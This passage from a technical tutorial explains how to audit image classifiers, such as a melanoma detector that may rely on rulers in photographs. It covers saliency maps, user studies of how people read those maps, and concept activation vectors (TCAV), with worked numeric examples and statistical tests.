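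This can happen even with a faithful map. For example, two classifiers might each score a patch of two neighbouring pixels, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right. Classifier E computes x₁ − x₂, so it gives a positive score only if the left pixel is brighter. Classifier F computes |x₁ − x₂|, so it responds to any contrast, as a simple texture detector would. For the patch (0.9, 0.1) and a grey baseline of (0.5, 0.5), both classifiers have a score of 0.8 and an integrated gradients map of (0.4, 0.4). To tell them apart, the auditor needs a patch for which the two explanations predict different scores. The mirrored patch (0.1, 0.9) works because E scores it −0.8 and F scores it 0.8.

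Some concepts have no location in an image. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* lists asymmetry among the signs that a good explanation should correspond to. Asymmetry is a relation between the two halves of a lesion, not a property of any single pixel.

A colour cast is hard to see on a saliency map because it covers the whole image. Suppose a bluish cast over a 380 by 380 photograph adds 2 points to the melanoma logit, while a ruler covering 5% of the photograph adds 1.2. The cast's 2 points are spread over 144,400 pixels, and the ruler's 1.2 points over only 7,220. Each pixel on the ruler therefore gets about twelve times as much of the logit increase from the ruler as from the cast. A viewer would probably notice only the ruler, although the cast has the larger total effect.

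A model can separate such properties if its developers design it to. *Edge- and Color–Texture-Aware Bag-of-Local-Features Model for Accurate and Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* presents a classifier with one stream for edges and another for colour and texture, each with its own map. For a photograph of basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the edge stream mainly captured pigmented structures and the other stream mainly blood vessels. Because the streams must be built into the model, this approach does not help a clinic that has already bought an ordinary classifier.

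### Adding up the values inside a mask

It would be wrong to conclude that saliency maps cannot be quantified. Kim and colleagues themselves concede that a map gives a number for every pixel, and a computer can add these numbers up. Let M be the concept's mask, meaning the set of pixels that the concept covers in photograph x. Then

concept total(x) = Σ mapᵢ(x), over all pixels i in M

With integrated gradients, the result is in points of logit. The average over a class's photographs is a single number for a chosen concept and a whole class, which is what the argument seemed to rule out. Here is the calculation for classifier A, with plain skin as the baseline and four photographs that it labels melanoma:

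| Photograph | Lesion | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.9) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| (0.15, 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| (0.4, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 0.5), no ruler | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.475 | 0.675 |

Rulers contribute more to the melanoma logit in this class than lesions do. But the average of 0.675 depends on both how much a ruler contributes when present and how common rulers are. Averaging over only the three photographs with rulers gives 0.9, which is a better basis for comparing classes. This figure still depends on how the rulers look. In a benign photograph with a greyer ruler, (0.8, 0.6), the ruler's total is only 0.3, although the classifier gives rulers the same weight of 3 in every photograph.

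The auditor should look at the spread across photographs as well as the average, because the average is 0 if rulers add 1 point in half of the photographs and subtract 1 in the other half. Totals also depend on the scale of the logits, so to compare two models, the auditor can divide each model's total by the standard deviation of its logit difference across the same photographs.

### What the total depends on

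The method needs a mask for every photograph that contains the concept. For ISIC 2019, someone would have to outline the rulers in thousands of photographs or trust software to do it. Asymmetry can't be masked, and a mask for a colour cast would cover the whole photograph, including everything else in it.

The method also needs a baseline that lacks the concept, ideally the same photograph with only the ruler edited out. Pixels outside the mask are then identical in both pictures and get 0, so by completeness the ruler's total is exactly the original's score minus the edited copy's score. But running the classifier on both pictures gives that difference without a map. The map is therefore most useful when nobody can produce a convincing edit, and in that case the total is only an approximation.

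Finally, the map has to be faithful, and a large total may not mean the model relies on the concept. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some models on pictures in which a text tag always accompanied one class. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other pictures changed the label to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10%. They used SSIM to compare the models' maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the tag.

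| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog photographs, model relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog photographs, normal model | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

In the dog photographs, the maps barely distinguished the models that relied on the tag from those that did not, and the plain gradient ranked them in the wrong order. SSIM probably exaggerates the problem, since a small tag leaves most of the ideal map empty and any map with large empty areas will resemble it. A normal model may also react to the tag a little, but not enough to change the label. With integrated gradients, a nonzero total indicates some reaction, but it is harder to judge whether the reaction is large enough to matter.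 Besides comparing the classifier with randomised copies, the auditor can compare the ruler's total with that of an equally large patch of skin.

A number computed from maps can also measure something other than what the auditor wants to know. *EnsembleSkinNet* reports an "explainability accuracy" of 93.6%, the share of photographs in which the Grad-CAM region and a dermatologist's outline of the lesion have an overlap of at least 0.7. This number is global, but like any comparison with an expert's outline, it measures agreement with the expert.

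### The caption experiment

Most people look at maps instead of adding them up. To find out what people can learn this way, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom. Each network's training set had a different level of noise in the captions. At 0%, every photograph of a cab had the word "cab" on it. At 30%, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in about three photographs out of ten.

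Each of the four networks could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which they used, Kim and colleagues tested them on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it relied mainly on the picture. Accuracy for cabs stayed high at every noise level. For cucumbers, some networks depended on the caption, and accuracy without captions rose with the noise level.

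They then computed their own measure, the TCAV score, for the picture and for the caption. The score is the share of a class's images whose logit for that class would rise if the activations moved in the concept's direction. To define the caption concept, they used images with the caption intact and the other pixels randomly shuffled. The scores closely followed the accuracy results. For cabs, the picture's score was high throughout, and for cucumbers it rose with the noise.

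For the comparison with saliency maps, 50 crowd workers looked at maps from the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker did six tasks on one network, one for each pairing of the three classes with the two saliency methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

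The workers' ratings identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or rated the wrong one higher. For cabs, they thought the caption mattered more to the 0% network and saw no clear difference for the 100% network. Workers were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

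The average was 52%, but whenever one kind of map led workers to the right concept, the other kind did not. Workers may therefore have drawn definite conclusions from the maps instead of guessing, but those conclusions depended on the method. This hardly helps an auditor, who doesn't know in advance which method to believe.

### How much the caption experiment proves

The experiment covered only two kinds of map, two noise levels and one task, and Kim and colleagues were testing their own alternative, TCAV. The comparison was also uneven, because they judged the maps by how untrained people interpreted them but read the TCAV scores directly. They could have measured the maps directly too, by adding up the values on the caption, whose position was known. The result is therefore evidence about how well people read the maps by eye, and how much information the maps contain remains an open question.

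The ground truth is also uncertain, because at 0% noise the caption and the picture always agree, so a network can learn to use both. Suppose the picture adds 1 point to the cab logit, the caption adds 2, and the network answers "cab" when the total is at least 0.5. It will classify every cab photograph correctly without a caption, even though the caption contributes twice as much as the picture when it is present. Workers who rated the caption higher for the 0% cab network might then have been right. A photograph of a cab with the caption "cucumber" would be a better test, because the two cues would point to different answers.

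This objection does not apply to the 100% network, whose training captions were unreliable. Workers still saw no clear difference for cabs with that network, so at least that part of the result holds.

### Can people recognise a faulty classifier?

Other researchers have given people more realistic tasks. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

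With maps from the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that had learned a shortcut. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the shortcut classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected other faulty classifiers, such as one trained on wrong labels, much more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong.

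*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the wrong-label task with a trained program in place of the participants. The program detected the fault with more than 95% accuracy from the predictions, but only 50–65% from saliency maps. A shortcut is harder to detect from predictions because it can leave most of them correct.

The 2022 study compared kinds of explanation among 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some knew that the classifier might have learned a shortcut, and others did not. These are the median ratings on the same scale of 1 to 5:

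| | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: shortcut model | Warned: normal model | Warned: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only participants who were warned and shown TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. SmoothGrad also lowered the median rating for that model, but only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Been Kim, the first author of the caption experiment, also co-wrote the 2020 and 2022 studies, so those studies are not fully independent support for TCAV.

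TCAV was not much more helpful than maps to participants who had not been warned of a shortcut, because a concept score can only reveal a shortcut that somebody thought to test. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. When a suspected shortcut is visible, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps on pictures that contain it, for the class associated with it. For the clinic, that means computing maps for the melanoma class on photographs that contain rulers.

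### Tasks in which maps helped

Colin and colleagues measured understanding more directly, by asking people to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. Each of the 1,150 participants saw only one kind of map, except for a control group that saw none. Another control group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier.

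The first task was to tell huskies from wolves, with a classifier that had learned to use the background. The second used two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the final round.

| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
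| Unrelated map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map for the huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were significantly better for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, which fits their distinction between "where" and "what". If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know what about the ears matters. Deletion scores did not predict which maps would help people.

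These results are more encouraging for the ruler question than those of the caption experiment, because a ruler, like the husky background, is visible, easy to name and separate from the object being classified. Unlike the caption workers, the participants also saw equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so they could compare photographs in which the animal and the background suggested different labels. An auditor can do the same by including melanomas without rulers and benign moles with rulers.

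*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* is a user study of LRP maps. According to Adebayo and colleagues, it found that the maps helped participants understand an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

### Trust in wrong predictions

A convincing map can make a wrong prediction look right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 950 participants in all. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with one prediction and its map, but not the species name, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

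In another task, participants saw four possible predictions with a map for each and had to choose the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Standard measures of how well a map locates the object had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the prediction.

*HIVE* had no comparison group without maps, so it does not establish that the maps caused the misplaced trust. Detecting errors is also a different task from detecting shortcuts. A classifier can rely on the right part of a bird and still predict the wrong species, and a faithful map of that mistake would look reasonable.

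### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Only some of the questions in recent user studies are relevant to reliance. *VisionLogic* (2025) had participants learn to predict a classifier's output from explanations and included a control group that saw no explanations, much as Colin and colleagues did. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at maps of photographs with at least two objects and had to identify each map's target without knowing the text prompt used to produce it. This study is the closest to the caption experiment, although the target is an object in a prompt and not a cue that a classifier may have learned by accident.

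Other studies measure how well a picture communicates. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants had to name an object from the parts of a photograph that a map had selected. *SketchXplain* (2026) showed people visualisations of faces for a fraction of a second and asked which expression they conveyed. People may succeed at both tasks because the selected parts make sense to them, whether or not the classifier uses those parts.

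The evidence from doctors is mixed. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that doctors generally like saliency maps. But in one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a classifier's predictions, and 88.5% when they also had SmoothGrad maps. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% were wrong.

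*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger benefit. Three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 scans with Grad-CAM. But they always read the scans without maps first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing each scan twice.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images. Adding explanations in dermatological terms to a classifier's predictions raised the dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on benign moles) by 2.8 percentage points. The explanations provided much more than a gradient map, so this gain doesn't show that maps alone help.

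All three results concern the accuracy of the doctors' diagnoses, not their ability to notice a shortcut.

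## Scoring a chosen concept with concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), lets an auditor test directly whether the network's melanoma output is sensitive to rulers. The auditor collects pictures with and without rulers and finds the direction in one layer's activations that separates the two groups. As in the caption experiment, the TCAV score is the share of melanoma photographs whose melanoma logit rises when the activations move slightly in that direction. The concept doesn't have to be one of the labels the network was trained on, as Kim and colleagues point out.

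### Collecting the images

The example images define the concept, so anything else they have in common becomes part of it. PAIR's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a guide from a research group at Google, describes a set of stripe pictures that all show T-shirts. The comparison group should then be T-shirts without stripes. If the clinic's ruler photographs mostly show large, dark lesions, the comparison group should contain large, dark lesions without rulers.

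The guide suggests at least 15 examples per concept as a rule of thumb, and says that a larger set is less likely to capture an unintended concept. Kim and colleagues sometimes used 30. The Captum software library's tutorial, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, uses 120. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used 60 or 100 for skin lesions, depending on the source of the concept labels.

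The comparison images are usually chosen at random. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that the choice of these images can substantially change what the resulting direction means. If the clinic compared its ruler photographs with random holiday pictures, the direction would mostly separate skin from everything else. Rahman and colleagues avoided this by taking both groups from the same pool of skin photographs.

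### Choosing a layer

The auditor also has to choose which layer of the network to use. Kim and colleagues think scores from late layers show a more direct influence on the prediction, and PAIR's guide typically recommends the layer closest to the prediction. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, because directions found for the same concept in different layers affect the output differently.

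For many standard networks, the last convolutional layer is a poor choice. In ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, the only steps after it are averaging over positions and one fully connected layer. The logit is a weighted sum of the averaged activations, so its gradient is the same for every photograph. (The same property makes Grad-CAM exact at this layer.) Rahman and colleagues point out that each run there must therefore score exactly 0 or 1. When they ran Captum's version of TCAV with its default settings, 95.8% of the scores were 0 or 1. An auditor who wants to know whether the network treats rulers differently in different photographs needs an earlier layer, with at least one nonlinear step between it and the logit.

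A convolutional layer with 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid has 100,352 activations. Kim and colleagues put all of a layer's activations into one vector, whereas Rahman and colleagues averaged each channel over the grid, which would leave 512 numbers for this layer. Averaging discards the ruler's position, which matters little when rulers can lie anywhere in the picture, and it leaves far fewer weights to fit from 100 images.

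### Finding the direction

Suppose the chosen layer has only two units. The ruler photographs have average activations of (3, 5) and the random photographs (0, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by the length gives

v = (0.6, 0.8)

This is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "ruler". Its length is 1, so that only its direction matters.

Kim and colleagues find the direction by training a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart by their activations. The boundary between the groups is a line when the layer has two units and a hyperplane when it has more. The CAV is the normal, the vector perpendicular to the boundary, and it points to the concept's side. In the example, a boundary halfway between the two averages would be

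0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ = 3.3

The left side is 5.8 for the average ruler photograph and 0.8 for the average random one.

According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026), the original software uses a linear support vector machine by default, which finds the boundary with the widest margin. Logistic regression is another common choice. Both can give a different direction from the difference of means because they depend on how widely the activations vary. If the two units vary independently and the second has four times the variance of the first in both groups, the best linear classifier for normally distributed activations has the direction (3, 1), or (0.95, 0.32) after scaling. It gives the second unit less weight because that unit is noisier.

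Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compared ways of computing CAVs and recommended the difference of means because it gave more stable results. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a measured speed-up of about 46 times for this method. They also found that, with the same amount of computation, its CAVs were at least as stable as those from classifiers.

If a classifier can't separate the groups, its normal has little meaning. The auditor should therefore hold back some of the images (Rahman and colleagues kept a quarter) and check the accuracy on them. Nicolson and colleagues report typical accuracies of 80–95%. Captum users should check their version number first, because version 0.9.0 reports an accuracy of about 50% even for two perfectly separable groups. This bug doesn't affect the CAVs.

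### Computing concept sensitivity

High accuracy shows that the ruler is decodable from the layer, but not that the network uses it. To find out, TCAV computes the gradient of the class logit with respect to the layer's activations and multiplies it by the CAV:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the vector of activations for photograph x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the melanoma logit. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the concept sensitivity S(x), the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move in the concept's direction.

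In the layer that classifiers A and B share, an ideal ruler CAV is (0, 1), because only the second unit responds to the ruler. A's gradient at that layer is (2, 3), so its sensitivity to the ruler is 3. B's gradient is (3, 0), so its sensitivity is 0.

In the two-unit example, the auditor computes the gradient for five melanoma photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
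| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 |
| 5 | (0, −1) | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so

TCAV score = 3/5 = 0.6

The mean sensitivity is 2.7/5 = 0.54.

Two CAVs can give the same score even when the sensitivities of individual photographs differ in sign. The trained classifier's CAV of (0.95, 0.32) would also give a score of 0.6, but the second photograph's sensitivity would become positive (0.32) and the fourth's would become negative (−0.32).

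### What a score of 0.6 means

A score of 0.6 means that for 60% of the melanoma photographs, a tiny step in the ruler direction would raise the melanoma logit. It doesn't mean that 60% of them contain a ruler, that the ruler accounts for 60% of the decision, or that removing it would change 60% of the labels. The photographs don't need to contain rulers, because the score measures how the logit would change if the activations became slightly more ruler-like.

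Five photographs are also too few. If each sensitivity were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, there would be a 50% chance that at least three of the five were positive. With the 166 melanomas that Rahman and colleagues used, a score of 0.6 would have a margin of error of about 0.07.

Wenkmann and Garreau describe a score near 1 as a consistent push towards the class, a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect, and a low score as a strong negative effect. The classifier may still use rulers heavily when their score is 0.5, if they raise the logit in half of the photographs and lower it in the other half.

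A score of 0 is ambiguous too. Classifier B gets 0 for the ideal ruler CAV because its sensitivities are exactly 0, which doesn't count as positive. A classifier in which rulers always lower the melanoma logit also gets 0. The auditor can tell the two classifiers apart only from the sensitivities.

### Sign or magnitude

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. This makes it easy to compare between models, because doubling all the logits doubles every sensitivity but leaves the score at 0.6. However, a photograph with a sensitivity of 2.0 counts the same as one with 0.002. If the three positive sensitivities in the example were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.6, although the mean would fall from 0.54 to about −0.18.

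Kim and colleagues mention that the score could use the size of the sensitivities instead of the share that are positive, and Captum reports both. Its tutorial tests whether stripes matter for 50 photographs of zebras. At one layer of GoogLeNet, the share was 1 with each of two random comparison sets, but the magnitude score was 2.2 with one set and 1.1 with the other. The share was steadier partly because it was already at its maximum and could not reflect any difference in strength.

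The mean sensitivity has units of logit per unit of distance in the layer, so it is hard to compare between layers or networks. Multiplying it by the distance between the two group averages gives a change in logit, which is easier to interpret. In the example, 0.54 × 5 = 2.7, so moving from a typical random photograph to a typical ruler photograph would raise the melanoma logit by 2.7 if the gradients stayed the same. In a deep network they generally don't, so this is only a rough estimate.

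Reporting the score and the mean together is sensible. If a clinic's classifier has a score of 0.9 and a mean of nearly zero, it reacts to rulers consistently but perhaps too weakly to matter.

### Comparing one concept with another

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Rulers and pen marks both put dark lines next to a lesion, so a high score for rulers may partly reflect the classifier's response to dark lines in general. To address this, Kim and colleagues use a relative CAV, which compares the concept's images with images of another concept instead of random ones.

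Suppose photographs with pen marks have average activations of (6, 1). The difference between rulers and pen marks is then (−3, 4), and the relative CAV is (−0.6, 0.8). The five photographs have sensitivities of −0.6, −0.7, −0.4, 2.2 and −0.8, so the score is 0.2. In four of the five, replacing a little of the "pen mark" with "ruler" would lower the melanoma logit. Comparing each concept with random photographs would not have shown this, because both concepts have a score of 0.6. (For pen marks, the difference of means is (6, 0) and the CAV is (1, 0).) The mean of the relative sensitivities is only −0.06, though, because the fourth photograph has a large positive sensitivity.

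When there are more than two concepts, the comparison group can combine all the others. To test stripes, for example, Kim and colleagues suggest pooling the images of dots and meshes. A relative score depends on which concepts are in the comparison group, so a high score for stripes over dots and meshes doesn't show that stripes matter much in absolute terms.

### Repeating the calculation and testing for significance

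Any two groups of images have some direction that separates them, even if both are random. The choice of random comparison images also affects the result. If another random set had average activations of (0, 3), the CAV would be (0.83, 0.55), the second photograph's sensitivity would rise from −0.1 to 0.14, and the score would be 0.8.

Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh batch of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 in either direction:

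t = (average score − 0.5) / (s/√n)

where n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their scores. A large t, positive or negative, gives a small p-value, which is the probability of a deviation at least this large if the true average were 0.5.

An auditor who tests many concepts will find some small p-values by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Kim and colleagues divide by 2, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. An auditor who tests seven concepts at two layers would need to divide by 14.

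The formula contains √n, so with enough runs almost any deviation from 0.5 becomes significant. The table shows what happens when the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.1:

| Runs | s/√n | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 0.0045 | 4.5 | 0.00001 |

The score is equally close to neutral in all three rows. The seemingly overwhelming result with 500 runs shows only that the average is not exactly 0.5. The auditor chooses the number of runs, so it is better to decide beforehand how far from 0.5 a score must be to matter, and to report the average and spread along with the p-value.

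Kim and colleagues vary the random images across the 500 runs but keep the same concept images and class photographs. The runs are therefore not 500 independent pieces of evidence about the classifier, and the test can't show whether another set of ruler pictures would give the same score. Rahman and colleagues used only 20 runs per concept but drew new concept images and new random images for each run.

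Some researchers compare the concept's scores with those of random "concepts" instead of with 0.5. Swapping two random groups reverses the CAV, which turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3 (if no sensitivity is exactly 0), so the average over many random pairs should be 0.5. But the Captum tutorial and Rahman and colleagues keep one random set fixed as the concept and change only the other. Any single set has peculiarities that can move its average away from 0.5. Rahman and colleagues compared their 20 concept scores with 20 random ones using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, and corrected for testing seven concepts.

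### What Kim and colleagues found in everyday photographs

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and Inception v3. Many of the scores came from relative CAVs. As expected, red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Dots also had a high score for zebras in one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, but the significance test rejected those CAVs. Among the textures whose CAVs passed, stripes were always the most important.

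The dumbbell test used 30 pictures of each concept, collected with an image search engine. "Arms" was more important than the other concepts tested. This agreed with earlier work by other researchers, in which a picture generated to strongly activate the network's dumbbell unit showed a dumbbell with an arm holding it. As in the ruler problem, the arm often appears beside the object without being part of it.

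They also tested gender and race, which were not among the networks' classes. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was associated with a particular race, as other researchers had suspected from looking at examples. The race concept had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers.

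The accuracy of the linear classifiers followed a similar pattern. It was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, and rose in later layers for more abstract ones such as objects and people. Kim and colleagues take this as a rough indication of where the network learns each concept, though it shows only where a linear classifier can detect the concept.

You can check what a CAV has captured by sorting pictures by how closely their activations point in its direction. "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" did this to pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. An auditor can do the same with lesion photographs. If the ones closest to the ruler CAV have hairs but no rulers, the auditor needs to recheck the example images.

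Most of these findings are persuasive because they match what people already believed about the pictures. People know that zebras have stripes, so they readily accept that the test was right to reject dots, but clinicians have no such expectation about rulers. Of these cases, only the caption experiment had a known answer to check the scores against.

### The case of the over-graded eyes

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors look for signs that are typical of particular grades, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment.

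For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for a sign that they don't. For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a relatively high score. Kim and colleagues saw this score as consistent with one of the network's errors, which was that it often gave grade 2 to eyes a doctor would have graded 1. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this aneurysm less weight for grade 1.

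This example shows how an expert might recognise a sign, compare its concept score with her own knowledge and suggest a correction, without reading hundreds of saliency maps. However, the score does not fully explain the over-grading. A high score for grade 1 means that the aneurysm direction raises the grade 1 logit, which on its own would make grade 1 more likely. The sign could cause over-grading only if it raised the grade 2 logit by more. A more direct test would compute the sensitivity of the grade 2 logit minus the grade 1 logit, using eyes whose correct grade is 1. An even better test would remove the sign from some of the photographs and check whether the grade changed.

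### A gradient at an internal layer

TCAV lets the auditor choose a concept and score it for a whole class, but it is still a gradient method. It uses the gradient at an internal layer instead of at the pixels, and measures sensitivity along one direction instead of to every pixel. The basic score doesn't multiply the gradient by the photograph, so it can't show a ruler's outline merely because the photograph contains one. It also doesn't need a baseline, but it still has other weaknesses of gradient methods.

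Adding the same term to every logit can change the TCAV score without changing the predictions. For example, subtracting 3 × (0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂) from both logits lowers every melanoma sensitivity by 3, which makes all five negative and reduces the TCAV score from 0.6 to 0. Using the melanoma logit minus the benign logit solves this problem, as it does for saliency maps.

Scoring the difference between the logits also makes it safe to follow the PAIR guide's advice for two-class models, which is that testing one class is enough because a concept that favours one automatically counts against the other. This is true of the difference, but when each logit is scored separately, a ruler can raise both and get a score of 1 for each class.

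Saturation can also hide a concept, for example when a photograph already contains such an obvious ruler that the melanoma logit has levelled off. The Captum tutorial reduces this risk by replacing the gradient at the photograph with the average gradient at five points along a path from a baseline. This follows integrated gradients but leaves out the multiplication by the difference between input and baseline. The score then depends on the choice of baseline, as it does with integrated gradients.

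Like any gradient, the sensitivity also describes only the effect of a tiny step, but the groups in the example are 5 units apart. A photograph's melanoma logit may rise over the first tenth of a unit and then fall over the rest, and the TCAV score would still count that photograph as one where rulers raise the melanoma logit.

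## Checking whether a concept score can be trusted

Two auditors who compute a concept score for rulers on the same classifier can get different scores, because each chooses their own example images, layer and method of computing the CAV. Even a repeatable score can reflect something other than rulers, such as the dark lesions that rulers tend to lie beside.

### Noise from the random images

Wenkmann and Garreau prove how fast the noise from the random comparison images shrinks. If the concept images stay the same, and the CAV settles on some limit as the number N of random images grows, then

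variance of the CAV ≈ constant / N

where the variance is the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries. Four times as many random images therefore halve the typical error. The result is easy to see for a difference of means, because the average of N independent images has 1/N of the variance of a single image. It also holds for logistic regression and support vector machines, and experiments with models for images, tables, text and image–text pairs agreed with it. A photograph's concept sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate.

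The TCAV score is different because it counts how many directional derivatives are positive. Suppose that, in the earlier five-photograph example, retraining the CAV with a new set of random images turns it by 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6).

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity with (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.1 | 0.1 |
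| 3 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (0, −1) | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Mean | | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| TCAV score | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The mean sensitivity hardly moves, but the score jumps by 0.2 because photograph 2 crosses zero.

Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300 and found that in most settings the variance of the TCAV score did not keep falling with the variance of the CAV. They attribute this to borderline photographs like number 2. The sign of the estimated sensitivity keeps changing indefinitely only if the true sensitivity is exactly zero, but when it is close to zero, the sign can take a very large number of random images to settle. If the true sensitivity is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.2 with 100 random images, the estimate is positive 52% of the time. With 10,000 images it is positive 69% of the time, and it takes about a million to make the sign nearly certain.

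To get a stable direction, for instance for removing a concept from a network's activations, they recommend a difference of means with as many random images as possible. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random images into several sets, computing a score with each and averaging the scores. The average of s independent scores has 1/s of the variance of a single score.

None of this reduces the noise from the concept images, which the theorem treats as fixed. For a difference of means, the total variance is

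V_c/n_c + V_r/n_r

where n_c and n_r are the numbers of concept and random images, and V_c and V_r are the variances of the activations within each group. With 60 ruler photographs, 300 random ones and equal variances, an unlimited supply of random photographs would lower the total by only 17%. An auditor in that position should look for more rulers.

### Replacing the yes-or-no vote

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, blame the instability on the jump at zero, where a tiny change in sensitivity turns a vote of 0 into a vote of 1. They replace the jump with a smooth curve:

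vote = Φ(κ × S/τ)

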